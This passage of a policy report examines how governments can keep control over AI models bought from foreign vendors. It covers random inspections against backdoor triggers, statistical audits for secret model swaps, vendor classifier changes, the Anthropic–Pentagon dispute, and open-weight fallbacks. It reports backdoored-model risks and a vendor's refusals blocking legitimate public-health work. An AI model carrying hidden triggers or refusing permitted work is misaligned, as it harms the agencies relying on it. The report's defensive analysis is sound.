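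The cheapest protection is to limit what the model can do. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that any organisation can contain a model on its own infrastructure without owning a frontier model. The customs service could let its model recommend a decision but not release cargo, and keep it off outside networks so it couldn't send data abroad. Officers could also open one in every hundred cleared containers at random, whatever the model recommended. This would work even if they didn't know the trigger. A smuggler who used it for 100 containers would have about a 63 per cent chance of losing at least one.

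## Who decides what the model will do after it is bought?

Random inspections would also catch unintentional errors. The vendor of a hosted model keeps changing it after the sale, usually to improve it or make it safer. An F-35 owner can at least delay new software for the aircraft, but a ministry can delay only some changes to its AI model and has to accept others on the day the vendor makes them.

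### What the vendor can change

The most visible change is a new version of the model. A customer can usually request a particular version by name until the vendor retires it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a public model. Requests to a retired model fail. Make, whose software links business programs together, told users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any automated task still calling Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would stop working after that day. This was three days after the US order against Fable 5, so a customer could have had to replace its oldest and newest models in the same week.

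Vendors sometimes make exceptions when they retire a model, but a ministry can't plan on that goodwill. Anthropic, for example, kept Claude Opus 3 available on request after retiring it in January 2026, partly because many users and researchers were attached to it.

The vendor also changes its rules on what customers may use the model for. Anthropic revises its rules every year. It announced the latest revision on 8 October 2026, effective 12 November, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). The rules also apply to customers who use Claude through a cloud company or a reseller. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn a customer it suspects of a violation, or to slow, limit or end the customer's service.

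Vendors tell customers least about changes to safety classifiers and hidden instructions, which they can make without changing the model's version name. A user may notice that a request has failed without learning that it would have worked a week earlier.

| Change | Is the customer told? | Can the customer refuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Yes, when it comes out | For a while, by staying on a named older version |
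| Retirement of a version | Yes, at least 60 days ahead for Anthropic's public models | No |
| New usage rules | Yes, five weeks ahead in autumn 2026 | Only by leaving, unless the contract gives it a right to refuse |
| Changed safety classifier | Often only when it blocks a request | No |
| Changed hidden instructions in the vendor's own app | Not necessarily | Only by building its own service on the model and writing the instructions itself |

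### The terms of Fable 5's return

Fable 5 returned under the same name but with the new classifier, which Anthropic had trained in consultation with the US government. The extra false alarms arose because Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin", meant to ensure that someone who finds a small gap in the filter reaches only harmless material. The margin on Fable 5 was already larger than on any earlier Claude model. According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers had reached only material within that margin, and the new classifier blocks that material too.

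Suppose programmers at a tax office in Estonia send 2,000 requests a day to Fable 5, and the share that a classifier blocks by mistake rises from 2 to 4 per cent. The older Opus 4.8 then answers 80 requests a day instead of 40. The programmers see a notice each time, but they can't choose the earlier classifier. The office also can't learn much from its tests of Fable 5 about the 80 answers that come from Opus 4.8. The real increase could be smaller or larger, since Anthropic gave no figure in its announcement.

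Few customers are ready for such a switch. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in an interview during the shutdown that most companies can't automatically fall back on another model, and that those that can haven't adapted their prompts or tested the results (Hendrix, 2026, *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*). He was thinking of a model that disappears completely. A partial switch does less damage but is easier to overlook.

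Anthropic settled these terms with American officials and partners that included Amazon. It also promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share the safeguards it builds in response for testing by the government. Anthropic may well develop its next classifier in the same way. Foreign customers read the terms on 30 June, a day before the model became available again.

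This process had an advantage, because the models would probably have stayed off for longer if dozens of governments had taken part, and most customers wanted them back quickly. Rasser accepts that the government may need emergency powers, but wants Congress to create an agency with a standard process, and eventually wants allies to recognise each other's reviews. Mutual recognition would presumably give a British or Japanese regulator some influence over a classifier, but an Estonian tax office would still have none.

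### Has the model changed?

A buyer can test for changes that the vendor hasn't disclosed. This is easiest if the buyer has a reference copy, meaning the same model running on a machine it trusts. It sends the same questions to the copy and to the vendor's service and compares the answers. Language models choose their words partly at random, so even two identical copies can give different answers to the same question. The buyer therefore has to compare many answers statistically.

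In 2024, researchers proposed comparing whole batches of answers from the service and from the buyer's own copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a method that needs only one answer from the service for each question. Suppose the buyer asks the service a question once and asks its own copy the same question 99 times. It scores all 100 answers by a fixed rule and notes where the service's answer ranks. If the two models are the same, every rank from 1 to 100 is equally likely, so over 200 questions about 20 of the service's answers should land in the top ten ranks. If 40 do, the buyer can be fairly sure that the service is running a different model, because chance alone would produce such a result in fewer than one in 10,000 such tests. The questions look like ordinary traffic, so a dishonest provider can't easily recognise them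 and send them to the right model.

*Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) tests a related method. The researchers asked several models follow-up questions, turned the replies into sets of numbers, and trained a simple classifier to identify which model each set came from. The classifier could often distinguish models of different sizes almost perfectly, even within the same family. A reseller that secretly replaced a large model with a cheap small one would therefore run a real risk of being caught. If a vendor slightly retrains the same model, the change is much smaller, and this experiment doesn't show that a buyer would notice it.

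The main difficulty is getting the reference copy. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) assumes that the auditor can run the model or knows a trusted provider that does. That works for an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, but no customer has a copy of Fable 5. A ministry that uses it can only compare the service's answers in March with those it saved in February. The comparison may reveal a change, but not whether the February model was the one the vendor described.

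Tests can also miss narrow changes. If a provider substitutes another model for one request in a hundred, a test of 200 questions will get about two answers from the substitute. A test will miss a stricter filter for chlorine unless some of its questions mention chlorine. Tests can raise false alarms too. *API-TAIL* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which different serving software changed a model's output although the weights and settings were identical. Even a clear statistical difference doesn't show whether the customs service's model has got worse at customs work.

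### Whose values does the model follow?

A buyer who knows exactly which version it is using still depends on the vendor's decisions about how that version behaves. Alignment dependency is reliance on a foreign vendor's choices about what a model values, refuses and reports. Some of these choices are public. Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. Both are long documents that describe how the models should behave. But American companies write them under American law, and a parliament in Lisbon or Nairobi can read them without having any formal say in the next edition. (Chinese models come with their own official values, as the censorship tests showed.)

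A model's refusals can get in the way of legitimate public work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A health ministry in Ghana might meet the same refusals and could ask for the same help, but Anthropic would have to decide whether to trust the ministry.

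In spring 2026, Anthropic's usage policy let the company itself decide whether to tailor the rules for "certain governmental customers", provided it judged the safeguards adequate, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*.

Reporting to the vendor's government is the least visible part of the dependency. Anthropic monitors how its models are used so that it can enforce its rules, and after the June shutdown it promised to tell the US government about significant patterns of misuse. If a foreign security service used the model in a way that resembled an attack, the US government might learn of it. That could be good if the service was preparing an attack, but a service testing its own country's defences would have reason to object.

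### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-documented dispute over a vendor's limits arose in the vendor's own country. The US Defense Department had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

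In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that his company could not "in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's request. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to defence, but said that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life.

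Hegseth had met Amodei two days earlier. According to an account the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth said other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" his department. He threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

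On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and wrote that American soldiers would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that, as far as it knew, its two exceptions had not affected any government mission. Amodei (2026) offered in *Where things stand with the Department of War* to keep supplying the models at nominal cost while the military replaced them.

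Two courts then reached different results under different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it.

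The evidence about who controlled the model is at least as interesting to other buyers as the rulings. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official responsible for research, had warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the department would be using a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. An official in Portugal or Kenya could raise the same concerns about any American vendor.

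The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence on this point. The Pentagon uses a special version of Claude, Claude Gov, and installed copies don't change. Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what the department asks it. It can't patch the model like ordinary software, so it has to train a complete replacement, which the department and its cloud suppliers test themselves before approving. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the two disputed limits, which existed only in the contract. The government eventually retreated from its claim that the company had backdoor access.

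Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court majority's answer, that Anthropic shapes Claude through training in each new version and the department can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". The same is true of any disconnected installation, where the buyer can keep the copy it tested but the vendor decides how later, better versions behave.

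### The same quarrel with a smaller customer

Even the Pentagon, with all its money and legal powers, did not get Anthropic to give way, but it could leave. It told its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and turned to other suppliers, including OpenAI, which announced a deal at about the time of the break. Anthropic says the Pentagon's designation has also cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

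A small state whose contract is worth perhaps $2 million a year could leave too, but this would have little effect on the vendor. The state has no law that can compel an American company to serve it, and most of the other top models also come from American companies with their own usage rules. It would do better to discuss any unacceptable limits with the vendor before signing. It might ask for tailored terms or for the kind of practical help that the American health agency received. Failing that, it could use an open-weight model and set the limits itself, if a somewhat weaker model is good enough for the work.

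Pressure can also remove a limit that a small state wanted to keep. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. A vendor that drops its limits for the Pentagon may decide it is simpler to drop them for everyone. A state that chose the vendor because of those limits would then have a different product because of a US policy made without considering that state.

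The limits that Anthropic defended were also drawn up with Americans in mind. The contract prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, and Amodei's statement supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. Other governments, such as those of Portugal or Kenya, shouldn't assume that these limits protect their citizens from American agencies.

### Should a foreign company be able to say no?

Some people are safer because a vendor refuses certain work. A government that wants to track its critics may control the police and the courts, but not a company in San Francisco. Anthropic reports that state media outlets and government propaganda offices have used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites. Its new rules put its bans on such campaigns in one section. In the American case, two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, supported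 Anthropic in their *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Preliminary Relief* (2026) and stressed the importance of the company's advocacy for guardrails. Laws can also lag years behind a technology, and a vendor may know its model's weaknesses before any legislator does.

The opposing argument is about who has the right to decide. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the Trump administration, complains in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* of the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. The appeals court worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The objection is even stronger abroad. American voters can replace the officials who regulate Anthropic, and American courts can hear its disputes. But if the Danish parliament lawfully approves a use of AI and an American company forbids it,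 Danish voters can't remove anyone at the company.

A vendor's limit is easier to justify if the buyer knows about it before signing. Anthropic told the Pentagon about its two exceptions in advance and in writing. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, thought that the law on supply-chain risks was aimed at deception and did not reach a contractor that openly enforced such terms. An elected government that signs a contract with a stated limit has used its authority, even if it would have preferred no limit. But it has not agreed to a limit, however sensible, that the vendor adds after the ministry has built its procedures around the model. Governments therefore have a reason to accept some vendor limits while insisting on notice of new ones. This doesn't wholly answer the objection, though, because a state choosing among three or four vendors with similar rules has less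 of a choice than the word "contract" suggests.

### Controls a buyer can keep

A buyer can ask the vendor for a fixed version. The contract should cover the classifiers and hidden instructions as well as the model's name, since Fable 5 changed between June and July but kept its name. A vendor will reasonably refuse to freeze a classifier that has a dangerous flaw. It might still agree to tell the customer, on the day it changes a classifier, what kind of request the change affects.

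Longer notice is probably easier to get. The Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, while a public customer has as little as 60 days to replace a retired version. Anthropic's terms for American schools offer a useful precedent. A material change to those terms doesn't apply until the school renews, unless both sides agree to it in writing. Material changes include any that raise the price or reduce the overall security or functionality of the service. A foreign ministry of education could reasonably ask for the same terms, and should have them explicitly list changes to model versions and classifiers as material.

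A buyer can add its own instructions and filters without the vendor's agreement. A tax office can instruct the model never to discuss a named taxpayer, and can run a simple program that removes names and tax numbers before a request leaves the building. On a hosted model, the office can use these controls to add restrictions but not to lift the vendor's.

Acceptance tests show whether the system still does the job, and the buyer has to repeat them after every announced change and at regular intervals in between. In February the customs service found that its model agreed with experienced officers on 97 per cent of old declarations. If it reruns 300 of them each month, it should expect about nine disagreements. A fall to 90 per cent would produce about 30, which would be obvious. A fall to 95 per cent would produce about 15, but an unchanged model would do that badly roughly one month in 25,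 so the service should run a larger sample before it complains to the vendor. The 300 should include plenty of declarations for fertiliser and chlorine, because a classifier is likely to interfere with those.

Finally, the service can require a person to approve any action that would be hard to undo, such as seizing a cargo or stopping a pension. This helps whatever the cause of a bad recommendation, provided the official has time to disagree with it. Officials who see hundreds of good recommendations a day tend to start approving them without reading. The service can guard against this by including a few recommendations that it knows are wrong. It should also count how often officials overrule the model. If they rejected 3 per cent of its recommendations in February and 8 per cent in March, the vendor may have changed something, and the service has reason to ask before the next monthly test.

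## Can a buyer keep operating if supply stops?

If the model stops working, the customs service needs somewhere else to send its declarations, which monthly tests do not provide. Its options depend on what it arranged beforehand. It could have a contract with a second foreign vendor, rent a model hosted in a domestic data centre, or keep a closed model on its own premises with no outside connection. It could also use an open-weight model as a fallback, meaning a second model that it can run itself if the main one becomes unavailable.

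### A second foreign vendor

The cheapest precaution is a second contract with another vendor. The buyer adapts its service's instructions to that vendor's model and sends it enough traffic to know that it works. This protects against outages, price rises and the failure of a vendor. Woodward and Rogoyski take the risk of vendor failure seriously because investment in the leading AI companies has far exceeded their earnings, although they expect that somebody would buy a failing one.

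A second vendor protects the service against a government order only if that vendor is subject to a different government. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point out in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the administration restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 soon after the June order against Anthropic.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise using at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producer states, plus one open-weight fallback. The most capable models come from the United States and China. A ministry that sends its requests to a Chinese company's servers replaces American control over the service and the data with Chinese control.

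The second vendor may also lack capacity for new customers. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. That happened in an ordinary week, and after a cut-off thousands of other customers would be looking for a replacement at once. A ministry that had already reserved capacity would have a much better chance of getting service than one opening a new account.

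### A cloud region at home

Hosting a foreign vendor's model in a domestic data centre does not make it safer from a cut-off, as customers of the big cloud platforms found in June. Local hosting also protects data less than the location suggests. The 2018 CLOUD Act lets American authorities with a valid legal order require an American company to hand over data it controls, wherever the servers are. A data centre near Lisbon run by an American company is therefore subject to both Portuguese and American law.

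The buyer can encrypt its stored files and keep the keys. This helps less with AI than with an archive, because the model normally has to work on readable text, which the operator's machines hold for at least as long as the model takes to answer.

A local company could own the building and the servers instead. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index from the Center for a New American Security, which found that about 70 per cent of national AI projects have at least one foreign partner, usually an American one. The Center concludes that states which build data centres to avoid relying on American cloud companies mostly end up relying on another layer of American technology, usually the chips.

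In November 2026 the United States, which already regulated shipments of advanced American chips, issued rules restricting remote access to those chips and to servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rules target China and, as they stand, pose little risk to a Portuguese ministry, but a state that rents computing power abroad now has another American policy to monitor.

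### A closed model behind a locked door

The Pentagon has the best-documented installation of a closed model that its vendor cannot access, and Anthropic cannot shut down the copies of Claude Gov it runs. As an American customer, the Pentagon needed no export licence to get the weights, but a foreign ministry would probably need the US government's approval before the machines arrived.

After that, nobody abroad could switch the model off by sending a command, but the licence could still expire. Suppose a ministry installs an encrypted model in January 2027, and the vendor supplies a new key every January. If the US government forbids the vendor to send the next key, the model stops in January 2028. The ministry might get months to prepare, whereas Fable's customers had no warning.

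The ministry could ask for a key that never expires, or for the right to keep running its last version if a government order prevents renewal. It could also ask the vendor to deposit a key with a third party outside the supplier state. A vendor worried about theft has good reason to refuse all of these requests, and a small customer can't easily insist. Even with a permanent key, the ministry would not receive improvements to the system after supply stopped.

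### An open model on the state's own machines

Several governments already build on open weights. Singapore's national model and K2-Think, from the United Arab Emirates, are both based on Alibaba's Qwen. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model, also based on Qwen, two days after the June shutdown. Graylin and Rosenwasser present Rio's announcement as a response to the American order. The city may have timed the announcement in response, but it had probably started work on the model before the order.

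A developer can't change or retire an open-weight model once it is in use, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A government that wants to act lawfully still has to comply with the model's licence. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use and has no end date. Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3, so a ministry's lawyers should read it before the ministry depends on the model.

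A government that has downloaded a very large model such as Kimi K3 also needs enough hardware to run it.

### How much hardware does Kimi K3 need?

To answer quickly, a model needs all its weights in the memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description published with the model, gives their released format as MXFP4, which uses four bits, or half a byte, per weight. The weights therefore fill 1.4 terabytes, compared with 5.6 terabytes at the common size of two bytes each. Ten of Nvidia's H200 accelerators, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, would be just enough to hold them.

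Ten accelerators are slightly too few. SemiAnalysis lists the weights as packed in groups of 32, and this format adds an 8-bit scaling number to each group, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per weight. The total rises to about 1.49 terabytes, which takes eleven accelerators.

Eleven would leave only about 60 gigabytes of memory for users' text. The model stores data on every conversation in progress, and a single conversation with Kimi K3 can run to a million tokens, or word fragments. A service with many users needs far more than 60 gigabytes.

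Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts, an average of $30,000 to $50,000 and 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per accelerator. The table uses these averages to estimate the cost and power needs of three sizes of installation with 141-gigabyte accelerators.

| Accelerators | Total memory | Left for users' text | Purchase price | Power |
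|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.55 terabytes | 0.06 terabytes | $330,000–550,000 | 14–20 kilowatts |
| 16 | 2.26 terabytes | 0.77 terabytes | $480,000–800,000 | 21–29 kilowatts |
| 64 | 9.02 terabytes | 7.5 terabytes | $1.9–3.2 million | 83–115 kilowatts |

A ministry that buys sixteen accelerators will pay more for each than a company that buys 100,000, but it may need fewer if it buys newer ones, which have more memory. NVIDIA lists a test of Kimi K3 on eight of its GB300 accelerators, which have about twice the memory of the H200. Moonshot recommends at least sixty-four accelerators, presumably so that the model can serve many people quickly. Eight new ones might be enough for a small office that needs a backup and can tolerate some waiting.

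The model needs less calculation than its size suggests. Its weights are divided into groups called experts, and it uses only 16 of the 896 experts for each token. About 104 billion weights, less than 4 per cent of the total, are active at a time. The rest must still stay in memory because the next token may need them.

Staff can cost as much as the machines. Keeping one engineer on duty at all times takes at least five people, which comes to $750,000 a year if each costs $150,000. Running sixty-four accelerators all year uses about $150,000 to $200,000 of electricity at 20 cents a kilowatt-hour. With the purchase spread over four years, the whole installation costs roughly $1.4 million to $1.8 million a year. A ministry that needs the fallback only in office hours could save much of the wages.

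Smaller models are much cheaper to run. In December 2026 Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose name indicates 35 billion weights. Stored at half a byte each, these would take up less than half the memory of one accelerator. A tax office could use a model of this size to sort letters and keep a larger one for difficult cases.

### The chips are still foreign

Every installation in the table depends on American chips. If the United States cut off sales to Portugal, the chips already in Lisbon would keep working. If one accelerator in twenty failed each year, an installation of sixty-four would lose about three a year, so six spares would last about two years. But the state could not add chips just when more offices wanted to use the fallback.

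The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require advanced chips sold abroad to include a way to verify their location. One method is to send the chip a message from a trusted server and time the reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and it has to go there and back, so a chip whose reply arrives within four milliseconds can't be more than 400 kilometres from the server.

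A location check would help catch smuggling into China and would not by itself disable anything. But the check relies on replies to a server, which a machine with no outside connection can't send. If a future rule required regular replies and penalized missed ones, a state might have to choose between complying and keeping its machines disconnected.

Chinese chips are a partial alternative. In early December the Chinese company MiniMax launched its M4 model, which supports Chinese-made chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the H200 still outperforms the Chinese accelerators available to China's own laboratories. A state that used both American and Chinese chips would be less exposed to either government, but its engineers would have to maintain two different systems.

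### How good is the fallback?

Kimi K3 is close to the leading closed models at office work. The table gives some of the scores Moonshot published with the weights. The last row is an Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess, and the other rows are percentages.

| Kind of work (test) | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about scanned documents (OfficeQA Pro) | 63.3 | 69.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
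| Spreadsheets (SpreadsheetBench 2) | 34.8 | 34.7 | 32.4 | 31.6 |
| Legal research (Legal Research Bench) | 44.2 | 49.5 | 48.1 | 43.8 |
| Company finance (CorpFin v2) | 71.6 | 71.8 | 64.4 | 66.7 |
| Professional tasks (GDPval-AA v2, Elo) | 1686 | 1747 | 1736 | 1593 |

Under the standard Elo formula, a 61-point lead means judges would prefer Fable 5's work to Kimi K3's about 59 per cent of the time. Many ministries could accept that gap. Kimi K3 also beat Claude Opus 4.8, the model Fable's customers could return to in June, on four of the five tests. But every model in the table got about two-thirds of the spreadsheet tasks wrong, so officials would have to check the work whichever they used. A small state would also need to test whether the ranking holds for its own forms.

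The fallback is much weaker for cyber defence, which includes finding security holes before attackers do. In the joint British and American test in July, Kimi K3 got about halfway, on average, through a simulated intrusion that the leading American models nearly completed. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also describes a test with 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The most capable models turned an average of twenty of these flaws into attacks that could run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 did so with none of them.

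The gap has narrowed, though. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at cyber tasks in June, had reached only step 11 of the same simulated intrusion, six steps short of Kimi K3. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one, since it had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

Both institutes have estimated the gap in months. AISI found that the best open models it tested matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier across a wider set of abilities. AISI found the same model about five months behind on short cyber tasks, so the estimate depends a good deal on the tests. AISI also warned that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5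 made in April.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer version of the fallback, on 4 November. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that the model scores about 46 to 47 on a general index of ability, 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. It has the same number of weights as July's Kimi K3, so a ministry that had bought machines for Kimi K3 could probably run the new model on them.

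### Why the supply of open models may shrink

Nearly all of this depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best models. The US government has also considered making those models harder to use. In 2025 the Commerce Department looked at adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would in effect block American access to their technology without a licence, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Stan reported in June, in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026), that an interagency panel had later approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

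After Kimi K3 appeared in July, officials discussed procurement restrictions and security warnings that would discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had still not put the Chinese open-model companies on the list over claims that they had copied American models.

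An American restriction would not directly forbid a Kenyan ministry to run Kimi K3, but it could make the model harder to obtain or host. Moonshot distributes the weights through Hugging Face, an American company, and American cloud firms host many open models. The US government can also attach conditions to sales of American chips. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the Emirates accepted limits on cooperation with China as one condition of getting American hardware. A state that bought American chips to run a Chinese model might later have to give up one or the other.

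Beijing could disrupt supply more, since it can stop a release altogether. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce led talks on restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The proposals covered both open and closed models, but they might apply only to future models and might never take effect (*China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026)).

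Later that month Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open source, and some observers thought this settled whether China would keep allowing open-weight releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees, because Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable in the same speech. Webster doubts that Beijing will stop the releases out of fear of dissidents, since it already watches and censors its internet closely. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to make Beijing stop them. If so, each new release becomes a little less certain as the models' cyber abilities improve.

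Chinese companies have their own reasons to publish their models, and these could change too. Open releases bring them attention, investment and staff. Webster adds that they are short of chips, which makes it hard to serve customers while training the next model. Letting others host the model eases that shortage. If a company later had plenty of chips, it might prefer to keep the customers for itself.

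In December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that sets conditions for releasing the weights of its new models, TechNode reports. The policy sorts each model into one of three tiers. DeepSeek can release a model that is weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model. A model that matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model needs further analysis, safeguards and approval. DeepSeek will publish the weights of a model at the global frontier only with documented evidence that the model stays safely below the company's red lines.

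Under the policy, DeepSeek assesses the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of control separately. It might therefore withhold a useful model that is harmless in most respects because the model is skilled at breaking into networks. This is a sensible safety rule, but it could leave the fallback further behind the best closed models as those become more dangerous.

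American controls on computing power could also slow the releases. EconoTimes reported in late November that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected that month, might not appear until 2027 because of such limits, and that Moonshot's next major model could take twelve months or longer instead of six.

### Download early and rehearse

None of these restrictions would remove a copy that a state had already downloaded. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.49 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive and downloads in a little over three hours at one gigabit a second. A state can therefore store the weights even if it can't yet afford the accelerators to run them. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping lawfully obtained weights locally, since a download site can be shut down as easily as a hosted service.

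The state should also save the software that runs the model, the licence as it stood that day, and a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change to the file. It makes sense to store models from several unrelated developers in case one turns out to have a serious fault or a backdoor.

Stored weights go out of date. If new releases stopped, a ministry still using Kimi K3 in 2028 would have a two-year-old model. That might hardly matter for summarising letters, but a cyber defence agency would be much worse off, because attackers would have moved on to newer models.

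Woodward and Rogoyski also want governments to regularly test switching to a domestic open-weight model, because small incompatibilities can stop a system that seemed ready. Kimi K3, for example, needs programs to send back its complete earlier answers, including its reasoning, at each turn of a conversation. A program written for another model may discard the reasoning, and testing would let engineers discover this before a cut-off.

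Suppose the customs service sends all its work to the fallback for one day every three months. The main model normally refers 300 of the day's 10,000 declarations to officers because its confidence is low, while the fallback refers 600. Each referral takes an officer two minutes, so the test day brings 20 hours of work instead of 10. The service now knows it would need one or two extra officers every day throughout a cut-off, and it can decide in advance where to find them or which checks to drop.

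A rehearsal also shows whether the machines can handle a full day's traffic. If they can't, the service needs a list of which work takes priority. For example, chemical shipments might stay on the fallback while officers process furniture by hand.

### What each kind of independence costs

Woodward and Rogoyski give order-of-magnitude estimates of the cost of four forms of independence that a state without a frontier developer can realistically buy.

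| Form | What the state gets | Estimated cost | Risk it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running models at home | Domestic machines that serve open or licensed models to government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign cut-off |
| Control of data | National authority over the data, and the legal power to audit systems in use | Modest, mainly for lawyers and institutions | Foreign access to sensitive data |
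| National models | Open models adapted to a language or a field of work | Single-digit millions of dollars per model | Needs that the market ignores |
| Evaluation and skills | Independent testing, and people who can run and adapt the systems | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use what the state buys |

The estimate for running models domestically is far above the price of one Kimi K3 installation because it covers a whole government and its critical infrastructure. At the prices above, $100 million would buy about forty groups of sixty-four accelerators. A small country could start with one group for its most urgent services, such as customs, hospitals and cyber defence.

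Evaluation is harder to scale down. At $20 million a year, it would cost Iceland about $50 per person. This is one reason for small states to share the work, just as European Union members already plan to share large computing centres.

A smaller state would struggle to train a frontier model on its own. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, which Woodward and Rogoyski call the working unit of frontier computing in 2026, costs up to $5 billion before any training begins. The state would also need researchers, who account for a quarter to a half of development costs, and the leading companies pay them very highly. Power and cooling infrastructure takes years to build.

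The cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, or 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Even at the slower rate, a state that spent $300 million on a run this year would need to spend about $1.7 billion two years later to keep up with the leading models.

European governments built Galileo, their own version of the American GPS satellite navigation system, although they were American allies. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal on purpose, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. A state that built its own frontier AI model would have to pay for replacements repeatedly, because a model can fall behind within months, while navigation satellites launched ten years ago still work.

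A state can train an older kind of model much more cheaply. Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, so a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions in 2026. As long as the state can download a better model for free, training its own adds little ability. But it does give the state a model whose training data it knows, and some protection if developers stop publishing good weights.

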